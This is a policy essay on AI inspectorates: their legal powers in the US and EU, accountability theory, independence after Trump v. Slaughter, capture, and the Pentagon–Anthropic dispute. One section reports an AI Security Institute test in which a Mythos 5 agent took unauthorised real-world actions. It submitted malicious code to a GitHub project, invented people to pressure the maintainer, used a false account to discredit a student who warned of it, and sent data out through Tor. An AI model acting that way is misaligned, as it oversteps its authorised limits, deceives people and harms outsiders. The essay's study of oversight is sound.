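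*Orkem* would probably not protect a model from testing. The company may have to hand over evidence that exists independently of its will, and the weights exist whether or not it cooperates. A model's answer to a test question is also not an admission by the company. A developer would do better to argue that the AI Office had demanded more access than it needed. The Court of Justice could review this, but no court appears to have ruled yet on the AI Act's power to evaluate models.

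### Which powers are secure?

| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Test a product already on sale | Secure | Secure |
| Demand specific documents | Secure if relevant, with review before penalties | Secure if necessary and proportionate |
| Require factual answers from a company | Mostly secure | Secure, but the company need not admit a breach |
| Make a company publish forecasts of risk | Doubtful | Not tested under the AI Act |
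| Enter premises with a judge's approval | Secure | Secure within the stated purpose |
| Enter premises without a judge's approval | Doubtful for AI, except in an emergency | Possible if national law allows it and courts can fully review it |
| Test private models or weights | Probably secure with prior review; no ruling | Probably secure if proportionate; no ruling |
| Make engineers do substantial new work | Doubtful | Uncertain |

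Constitutional rights would therefore not prevent Congress from creating a strong AI inspectorate. Inspectors could read internal records, enter laboratories and probably test unreleased models, as long as a developer could go to a judge before it faced a penalty. The power most likely to fail in an American court is unannounced entry without a warrant, but officials could get a warrant in secret and keep nearly all the surprise.

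## What does the theory of accountability among state agencies ask of an inspecting body?

A developer can go to court to stop an inspector who demands too much, but it has no reason to complain about one who asks for too little. Political scientists have studied how other parts of the state can catch this second kind of failure. Much of their theory developed in response to the weak checks on presidents in Latin America.

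### What horizontal accountability means

In the 1990s, many countries held fair elections but had little else to restrain their rulers. Voters could remove a president every few years, which political scientists call vertical accountability, but between elections presidents ignored, co-opted or dismantled the courts and audit offices that were supposed to control them. In *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, O'Donnell (1998) described these countries as lacking horizontal accountability, which depends on state agencies that are "legally empowered—and factually willing and able" to act against possibly unlawful conduct by other state agencies. Their actions can range from routine oversight to criminal penalties or impeachment.

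An audit office with wide powers but no staff does not meet this definition because it cannot act. An office whose director hopes for a job from the minister may be unwilling to act. O'Donnell also limits the term to conduct that may break the law, so it does not cover an auditor's complaint about lawful but wasteful spending.

O'Donnell (2004), in *Accountability horizontal*, the Spanish version of a 2003 chapter, explains why agencies that check the powerful are hard to design. People want a government strong enough to make binding decisions, but they also fear a government that strong. The agencies' officials may be no more trustworthy than the powerful, so somebody has to check them too. O'Donnell thought no constitution could settle this conflict for good, but that democracies ease it by building distrust into their institutions.

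The theory of accountability among state agencies distinguishes two kinds of agency. The legislature, the executive and the courts are "balance" institutions, which act against each other only occasionally, often in dramatic conflicts that look partisan. "Assigned" agencies, such as ombudsmen and audit offices, watch continuously for particular kinds of wrongdoing and can build up technical skill. An AI inspectorate would work much like an assigned agency, except that it would mainly watch companies.

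Two later definitions help show where a check fails. Andreas Schedler (1999) divided accountability into answerability, officials' duty to inform others and explain what they are doing, and enforcement, the capacity to punish those who violate their duties. Mark Bovens (2007) described accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, including informal ones such as bad publicity.

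For example, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced AI models. Henna Virkkunen gave the figures in a reply to Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In Bovens's terms, the Commission was the actor and Parliament the forum. Müller got an answer, but he could not make the Commission hire anyone.

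### Can bodies of equal rank hold each other to account?

Erika Moreno, Brian Crisp and Matthew Shugart argued in 2003 that officials are accountable only to someone who can punish them, above all by removing them from office. A president and a legislature that are each elected by voters normally lack that power over each other, so the three scholars saw their relationship as one of exchange rather than accountability. They therefore attributed weak oversight in Latin America to weak elections, and wanted to reform parties and electoral systems first.

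O'Donnell thought those reforms were necessary but not enough. He accepted that state bodies often bargain with each other, but reserved the term horizontal accountability for cases in which one body invokes the law to prevent, cancel or punish another's presumed wrongdoing. A court, for example, can annul a ministry's unlawful decision without bargaining with the ministry or having the power to dismiss the minister.

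A legislature that followed O'Donnell would give courts, auditors and other regulators clear legal grounds to challenge an AI inspectorate, while one that followed Moreno and colleagues would first decide who appoints and removes the inspectorate's director and who controls its budget.

A British dispute shows why the second design matters. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute (AISI) for an inquiry into AI and work. In a letter to the institute's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed a date when members would be away. Byrne sent a copy to the minister for AI. The government can dismiss the director but the committee cannot, so Moreno and colleagues might expect copying in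 the minister to have more effect than writing to the director.

O'Donnell's concept would not cover this dispute, because a slow reply to a committee is not obviously unlawful. It also would not cover an AI inspectorate's failure to ask hard questions, which seems the most likely failure. Under the AI Act the Commission "may" request information, so an official who never does has probably broken no law. Courts are a good remedy when an inspector exceeds its powers, but control over appointments and money is probably more useful when it neglects them.

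### Regulating the firm and overseeing the inspector

When the AI Office demands documents from OpenAI, it is regulating a company, not another state agency, so O'Donnell's definition of horizontal accountability does not apply. The definition does apply when the Court of Justice reviews the AI Office's decision or the European Parliament questions the Commission about it, because one public body is checking another. The AI Office is thus a forum for OpenAI and an actor before the Court and Parliament.

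A strict inspector can therefore be unaccountable, and a well-supervised inspector can be useless against companies. The theory applies directly to the oversight of the inspector. It applies to the regulation of companies only by analogy, because a body that checks firms needs many of the same things as a body that checks ministries. O'Donnell's work suggests five:

1. **A legal mandate.** The law should say what the body may do and where its authority ends, so that others can tell when someone has interfered with it.
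2. **Independence from those it checks.** An AI inspector needs distance from developers, and also from politicians who want to favour or punish them.
3. **Money and staff.** O'Donnell wanted preventive agencies to be highly professional and to have adequate resources of their own.
4. **The power to start inquiries.** An agency that has to wait for a complaint or an invitation can't prevent much.
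5. **A network of other bodies.** O'Donnell thought that agencies are rarely effective alone and that major cases usually depend on the courts.

| Requirement | EU AI Office | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Yes | No statute of its own | No statutory powers |
| Place in government | Inside the European Commission | Inside the Commerce Department | Moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026 |
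| Money and staff | 71 people in its two enforcement units | About $10 million a year | About £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced |
| Starting an inquiry | On its own initiative | With the developer's agreement | With the developer's agreement |
| Network | EU courts, Parliament, auditors and ombudsman | Congress and auditors; few decisions for courts to review | Parliament and auditors; few decisions for courts to review |

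### How the three bodies measure up

A mandate protects an agency as well as empowering it. O'Donnell argued that an institution is autonomous only if it has boundaries that some actors respect and others will defend. In July 2026 the British government abolished its technology ministry and moved responsibility for working with AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). No statute fixed the institute's place in government or its duties, so Parliament did not have to approve the change. The American Center is just as exposed to reorganization. The AI Office is safer because the AI Act sets out its tasks, although the powers legally belong to the Commission, whose members make the final decisions.

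The Commission's members may not take instructions from governments, but they have goals besides enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission lists units for "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and for innovation policy within the AI Office, so the same organisation both promotes the industry and polices it. The Commission also has to deal with American trade threats. Soares reported that when it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But if a case moves slowly, outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is fear of tariffs, legal caution or a shortage of staff.

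The British institute is closer still to political leaders. Its director since August, Henry de Zoete, is a long-standing government adviser who helped to set it up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI. A regulator further from government might have struggled to get a prime minister's attention, but the institute also needs a way to publish warnings that embarrass the government without the prime minister asking it to.

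The AI Office's two enforcement units would grow from 71 people to about 110 with the posts expected in 2027, based on figures in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200.

The AI Office also competes for staff with other public bodies. Transformer found that at least two AI Office employees had moved to the British institute in 2025. It put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million the institute started with.

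Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, almost nine times the $10 million budget of its American counterpart, the Center. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a private audit offering moderate assurance costs $1 million or more. At that price, the Center's whole budget would pay for at most ten audits a year, with nothing left for research or security. No current figure for the Center's staff appears to be public. In October the British government promised AISI a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

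AISI, the best-funded of the three bodies, has thus gained skill but has no power to make a developer act on its findings, and the body with legal powers is short of people. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a House of Lords debate in which a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister answered that the government had advised companies and regulators about the risks. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended voluntary testing in August but did not rule out a law.

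Voluntary testing also weakens the network of institutions that can check the tester. A developer that receives a binding order can take it to court, where a judge will examine what the officials did and why. When testing happens by agreement, there is usually no order to examine. The AI Office faces a much denser network, but O'Donnell warned that too many checks can paralyse decision-making. Couso (2017), in *On 'Horizontal' and 'Vertical' Accountability in Present-Day Latin America*, thought that courts in some Latin American countries had since taken over too much of politics. If a developer could suspend every request for logs by going to court, the evidence might be out of date before an official read it.

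### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent AI regulator

For about 90 years, Congress could place a regulator under a group of commissioners whom the president could remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The best-known example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has demanded information from OpenAI and other developers. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost 6–3 at the US Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

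Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that officials who use that power answer to the president only if the president can remove them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which in 1935 had protected FTC commissioners from removal at will on the theory that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The Court's view of accountability resembles that of Moreno and colleagues, because officials answer to a president who can dismiss them, and the president answers to the voters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, objecting that the ruling upset more than a century of practice dating to the first modern independent agency in 1887.

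The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but it would probably also apply to an AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". That includes making binding rules for companies, deciding cases against them and suing them on the government's behalf. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep their protection against removal without cause because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack.

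Congress therefore probably can't create a commission that can punish AI developers and whose members are protected from being fired by the president. It could still limit a president's influence through voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a large majority to approve any action. Suppose a five-member AI commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four votes to open a case. The president's party could not then open a case by itself to harass a critic. But the president could stop the commission from opening any cases by firing the two opposition members, as Trump did at the FTC, because only three members would remain.

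Another option is to separate finding facts from punishing companies. The Court noted that not every office carries executive power, and cited a passage in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) accepting that officials outside the president's control may do the kind of investigative work Congress could give its own committees. Congress could therefore try placing an AI inspector in the legislative branch, alongside its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The inspector could study developers, publish reports and perhaps demand documents, while an executive agency brought any case for penalties. A power to enter laboratories would be harder to defend legally, because forced entry looks much more like executing a law against a private party.

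States have more freedom, because the ruling rests on the part of the federal Constitution that concerns the president. California or New York could still protect the head of an AI agency from dismissal by the governor if the state's constitution allowed it. The ruling would change little for the FRONTIER Act, which would put its main official inside the Commerce Department anyway.

### How an inspector can fail

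A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the firms it is supposed to check, as has happened in banking and aviation. A tester that relies on developers' consent is especially vulnerable to capture, because it could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued in 2025 that safety evaluation must be insulated from partnerships with industry.

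The British government has since moved closer to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a new state programme on biological risks, more than the £165 million of public money, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. techUK had also asked the government to give AISI more money. Honest firms benefit from a credible tester, so this support is not proof of capture, but the institute's budget and its access to models now depend partly on the industry's goodwill.

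Individuals' ties to developers can also create conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it saw "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. The same question applies to an AI inspectorate, which will need to hire from a small group of experts with ties to developers.

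A government can misuse an inspector by having it investigate a critic or by stopping it from investigating a friend. The law handles the first abuse much better. A harassed developer can challenge an order in court, but American courts have presumed since 1985 that they should not review an agency's decision not to act on a possible breach. In the EU, complainants generally can't force the Commission to open a case against a company either. So although O'Donnell wanted the network to end in the courts, it will often end in the legislature when the complaint is about neglect. O'Donnell suggested giving opposition parties an important role in directing anti-corruption agencies. For an AI inspectorate, the opposition could at least chair the committee that receives its reports and reviews its budget.

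The inspector can also leak the secrets it collects. 10 Downing Street cited a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Inspectors who work on the developer's premises have less to leak, but an accident at the British institute showed that they still need an outsider to check their security.

### Who investigated the tester?

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated networks built for hacking practice. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and tested them without the developers' misuse filters, to see what a capable attacker could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine of these runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was tested in 43 runs, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in 35.

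In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

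Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, had warned the maintainer that the code was dangerous. The agent used a second false account to try to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent was still running when it replied to Demir, so he must have spotted the attack before the institute stopped it. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour.

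AISI was frank about its own mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no live monitoring of the test. Errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits. AISI had also been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. It promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and in October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

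But the institute investigated itself, working with Anthropic and OpenAI, which had their own interest in how it explained their models' behaviour. The institute said it intended to have METR, the research organisation that examined the OpenAI incident, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still discussing its scope. No such review appears to have come out by early December, four months later. OpenAI, although a private company with secrets to protect, published an outside review of its own incident about five weeks after disclosing it.

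Parliament's science committee did not mention the institute's own test when it wrote to Narayan, a month after the institute disclosed its incident on 4 August. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, the committee asked four questions about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, including whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

In Bovens's terms, the institute gave a full account of itself, but no public body with power over it appears to have questioned that account and passed judgement. A student and a volunteer project provided the outside check that worked. Some political scientists call checks by the media and civil society "diagonal" accountability, to distinguish them from checks by other state bodies. *Constraining Governments*, by Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, measures the two separately. Demir could help stop the attack, but he had no right to see the institute's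 logs.

The government has since set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit could become the missing investigator if its remit covers public testers as well as companies and it does not answer to the minister responsible for the institute. A law could also require the institute, as governments want to require developers, to report a serious incident to an outside body by a fixed deadline, preserve the logs and let that body choose who examines them.

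## How can a check work when the checked party is a private firm?

The British government can move, merge or close the AI Security Institute because the institute is part of the state, but it has no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic. A government that wants to check a developer therefore needs other ways to make refusing an inspection worse for the developer than allowing it.

### What Madison's checks rely on

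In *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the US Constitution, James Madison argued that a constitution must first enable the government to control the people it governs, and then oblige it to control itself. His remedy, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", concerns the second task. Each official should have the legal means to resist the others and a personal reason to do so, because officials who defend their office also protect their own power. Inspecting a company belongs to the first task, and much of the arrangement he described is therefore missing.

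A company can move abroad to avoid an auditor, which a ministry cannot do. OpenAI moved its Italian privacy case away from the Italian authority by setting up a subsidiary in Ireland. State officials also share legal duties under one constitution, whereas a company's directors mainly owe duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares.

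Mutual dependence also works differently between a state and a developer than between branches of government. A legislature needs the executive to carry out its laws, the executive needs the legislature to approve its budget, and neither can leave. A developer, by contrast, can decline to offer a product in a country whose rules it dislikes.

Ambition may even help the company if an inspector hopes to work there. George Osborne, Britain's former finance minister, joined OpenAI in December 2025 and leads the programme through which it offered the EU one of its models. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* suggests that the programme may be as much about lobbying as anything else. Rival developers have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they share an interest in keeping inspectors out.

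### Making refusal expensive

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane looked for substitutes and listed seven types of accountability. The paper concerns organisations that often have no government in common. Superiors (hierarchical) and parent organisations (supervisory) control their agents. Funders can withhold money (fiscal), courts can enforce rules (legal), and customers and investors can leave (market). Similar organisations can refuse to cooperate (peer), and anyone can damage an organisation's reputation (public reputational).

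Several of these checks work without a shared constitution, but customers and investors can punish a developer only for what they know about. A developer that keeps inspectors out also leaves its customers uninformed, so market and reputational pressure work best after someone else has obtained the facts.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €36.5 billion expects an inspection to reveal a problem that would cost €500 million to fix. The maximum fine for refusing access to a model under the AI Act is 3% of turnover, which is about €1.1 billion for this company. If the company thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance of that fine, its expected cost of refusing is about €274 million, so refusing is cheaper. Granting access would be cheaper only if the chance exceeded about 46%. A government can change this calculation by raising the penalty or making it more certain.

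Losing access to a market is a larger penalty than a fine, because the company gives up all its future sales there. The threat is weak if the company does not sell in that market, if people have already downloaded the model's weights, or if banks and hospitals rely on the product so heavily that officials hesitate to remove it.

If a company needs an inspection before it can get a licence, it has a reason to let inspectors in quickly, because it loses revenue until it does. A company that faces a fine may instead gain from every month of legal argument. No American developer currently needs a licence to train a model. If one country required a licence only for training, companies could train their models elsewhere and still sell them in that country. Licensing also favours large companies that can afford the paperwork, and officials could withhold a licence to punish a critic.

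Public contracts can give a government access that no general law provides. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret security clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. But a contract covers only what the government buys, and officials who depend on a supplier may not want to publicise its faults.

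Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can give a company a financial reason to disclose evidence in court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a judge can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company does not. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, and a company worth €50 billion cannot pay for a disaster that costs €500 billion.

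Duties on named officers come closest to Madison's idea, because they give someone inside the company a personal reason to cooperate. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. A manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent certain offences, such as ignoring the demand, can go to prison for up to two years. These duties work poorly if the manager lives abroad or has too little authority to overrule the chief executive. The threat of prison may also make managers less willing to speak to inspectors.

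Whistleblowers reduce what a company gains by withholding information from officials, who may learn it anyway and then know exactly which document to demand. EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a European court would struggle to get an engineer in San Francisco reinstated. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves managing the most serious risks. Many employees also own shares in their company, so a damaging report could cost them money even if they keep their jobs.

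### Regulating the company instead of the model

These pressures help only if the law covers the activity that officials want to examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying frontier AI laws to large developers as companies, regardless of which models they build or how people use them. The trigger could be a company's annual spending on AI research or computing power. They estimated that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems.

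They mainly object to using training compute to decide which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that probably fell below that threshold yet beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It did so partly by using more computation for each answer, which does not count toward a training compute threshold.

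Training compute is also hard to define. When legislators first proposed such limits, most observers thought pre-training used about 99% of a model's training compute. By 2025 observers put the share used by later training at 10 to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. If one model finds a more efficient way to train the next, lawmakers would have to decide whether the duties attached to the first model also apply to the second. An inspector could spend months on such questions before looking at any safety practice.

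A company's accounts are easier to check, and the company remains while its models change, somewhat like the fixed office of a state body. This continuity also makes it easier to inspect work not tied to any single model, such as protecting secret training methods or stopping an employee from sabotaging safety systems. Regulators could have used an entity-based law to ask OpenAI about its sandboxes in July 2026 without first establishing whether the agents' research model was on the market.

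A spending threshold can still miss a small company that learns to build a dangerous model cheaply. A large company might divide its research among affiliates, so the law would have to add up spending across the corporate group. Inspectors would still need to test individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some rules about models and uses, but want the company to be the main focus. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its stricter duties depend on a company's revenue and spending, but apply only if the company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

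### Does great power create public duties?

Some people argue that a company with enough power over the public should have some of the duties of a government. American courts have rarely accepted this argument. Under the state action doctrine, constitutional rights generally restrict governments, not private companies.

The most famous exception is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). A shipbuilding company owned the town of Chickasaw, including its streets. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, refused to stop handing out religious literature there, and a court convicted her of trespassing. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that the company had to respect her freedom of speech because it ran the town much as a public authority would.

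The Court kept the exception narrow in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run public-access television channels, and two producers said the non-profit had punished them for a film criticizing it. The Court held 5–4 that the non-profit was not a state actor, because governments have not traditionally and exclusively run such channels. Training AI models has not traditionally been an exclusive government function either.

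A company can also become a state actor if the government compels a particular action or acts jointly with it. A developer that helped an agency run a surveillance programme might have to respect constitutional rights in that work, but a government contract alone would not make it a state actor. In 1982 the Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, even though at least 90% of its budget came from public money. Even if a developer counted as a state actor, people could sue it for violating their rights, but inspectors would not gain a right to enter its offices.

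Legislatures have much more freedom to impose public duties. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices that Chicago grain warehouses charged. It reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control.

The risk to outsiders is a better reason for inspecting AI developers than their market power. Chicago's grain trade had few alternatives to those warehouses, but a customer who distrusts one AI developer can often switch to another. Switching could not have protected Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it. The risk to outsiders also justifies a narrower duty, under which developers must let officials check the dangerous work but need not serve every customer or publish all their research.

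### When the state needs the developer

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic made no such offer for Mythos Preview. The Commission could not yet compel either company. The Decoder reported that a Commission spokesman would not say whether officials had formally asked for Mythos. He also could not yet say which EU body would receive OpenAI's model, or exactly how officials would keep it secure.

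Europe needed these models for its own defence as well as for regulation. A member of the European Central Bank's board told banks to prepare quickly for attacks that used Mythos, and warned that lack of access made preparation more urgent. According to Raconteur, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of its expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. This competition meant EU officials could study similar abilities without Anthropic's agreement, although they still depended on an American company.

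By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, a later model, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Commission had gained its enforcement powers five weeks earlier, but American export controls also affected the timing, so the new powers may not explain why the agency got access. The agency doesn't enforce the AI Act. A company that negotiates access can offer it to a body that wants help with defence before offering any to one that can fine it.

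Despite OpenAI's offer, the Commission did not treat the company leniently on everything. It was already considering whether to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, and it designated the service in August. The Commission could act because OpenAI had millions of European users it wanted to keep.

The US government can also retaliate against European enforcement. President Trump's threat in July over the EU's fine on Google concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, but it also matters for the AI Act. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office had named European companies, including SAP and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept up what it called discriminatory treatment of American firms. Such retaliation can harm exporters uninvolved in the case, who may then press Brussels to back down.

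If such threats reduced the chance of a maximum fine from 1 in 4 to 1 in 10, the expected cost of refusing in the earlier example would fall from €274 million to €110 million, even if the company never won a case or asked for help. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The Commission could make political pressure easier to detect by publishing a deadline for ruling on each refusal of access and explaining any delay.

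### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has used a public contract to put pressure on an AI developer. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later asked it to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told Anthropic to give way within three days or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military work. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the interest of national defence, to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the threats were contradictory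 because they implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government later described a narrower ban in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

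The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic's restrictions qualify? | No | Yes |
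| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The two laws are worded differently, which explains part of the conflict. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court read "manipulate" to include training restrictions into a model, even without bad intent. But the wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The California court was also reviewing the president's order and Hegseth's wider ban, which are harder to explain as a dispute over one contract term.

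In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit stressed that Claude's built-in limits had stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work as intended during a military operation. Thayer (2026), writing for an advocacy group that backed the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise officials or decline their business, but thinks the Pentagon must be able to make firm demands of a supplier whose product is critical to its missions.

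That is a better reason to choose another supplier, which both sides agreed the Pentagon could do, than to threaten a company's other customers. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Officials could use the same threat to demand a model's weights, and no inspection law would limit what they took or why.

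A safer law would let the government suspend a developer's contracts only if the developer refused a specific inspection order that a judge had upheld. The law would fix the length of the suspension and end it early if the company complied. Refusing would still be expensive, but officials could not impose the same penalty on a company for giving a newspaper interview.

The lawsuits also let a company check the state. The California case revealed documents that Anthropic had not seen before it sued, and showed that the department's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly control Claude after delivery. An inspector reviewing the Pentagon's decision would have wanted much of the same evidence.

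Courts offer uneven protection, however. The California court blocked the measures before it within weeks, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the harm to "a single private company" against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. A smaller company might have run out of money before either court ruled.

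### When a developer works for the state

Inspecting a developer may reveal little about how the military uses its models. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or technically enforce its contractual limits on use. To find out whether officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, an inspector would need the Pentagon's records. The inspector would then be checking a state body as well as a company, and the check on the state body would be horizontal accountability in O'Donnell's sense.

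National security law often prevents inspectors from examining how military and security agencies use a private firm's AI. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a general-purpose model used in such a system is also sold to the public, the European Commission can still examine how the company tests and protects the model, but not how an army uses the system. In the United States, inspectors would usually need security clearances and the consent of the agency that controls the classified records.

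The agencies that already have clearance may also have conflicts of interest. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) test powerful models before release. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos. An intelligence agency can understand a model's hacking abilities better than most inspectors, but it may want to keep those abilities secret for its own operations.

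Congress can investigate both the agency and the developer, but President Trump has made this harder. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House before answering congressional inquiries, and to withhold anything the administration considers privileged. Companies that disobey could lose current contracts and future federal work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

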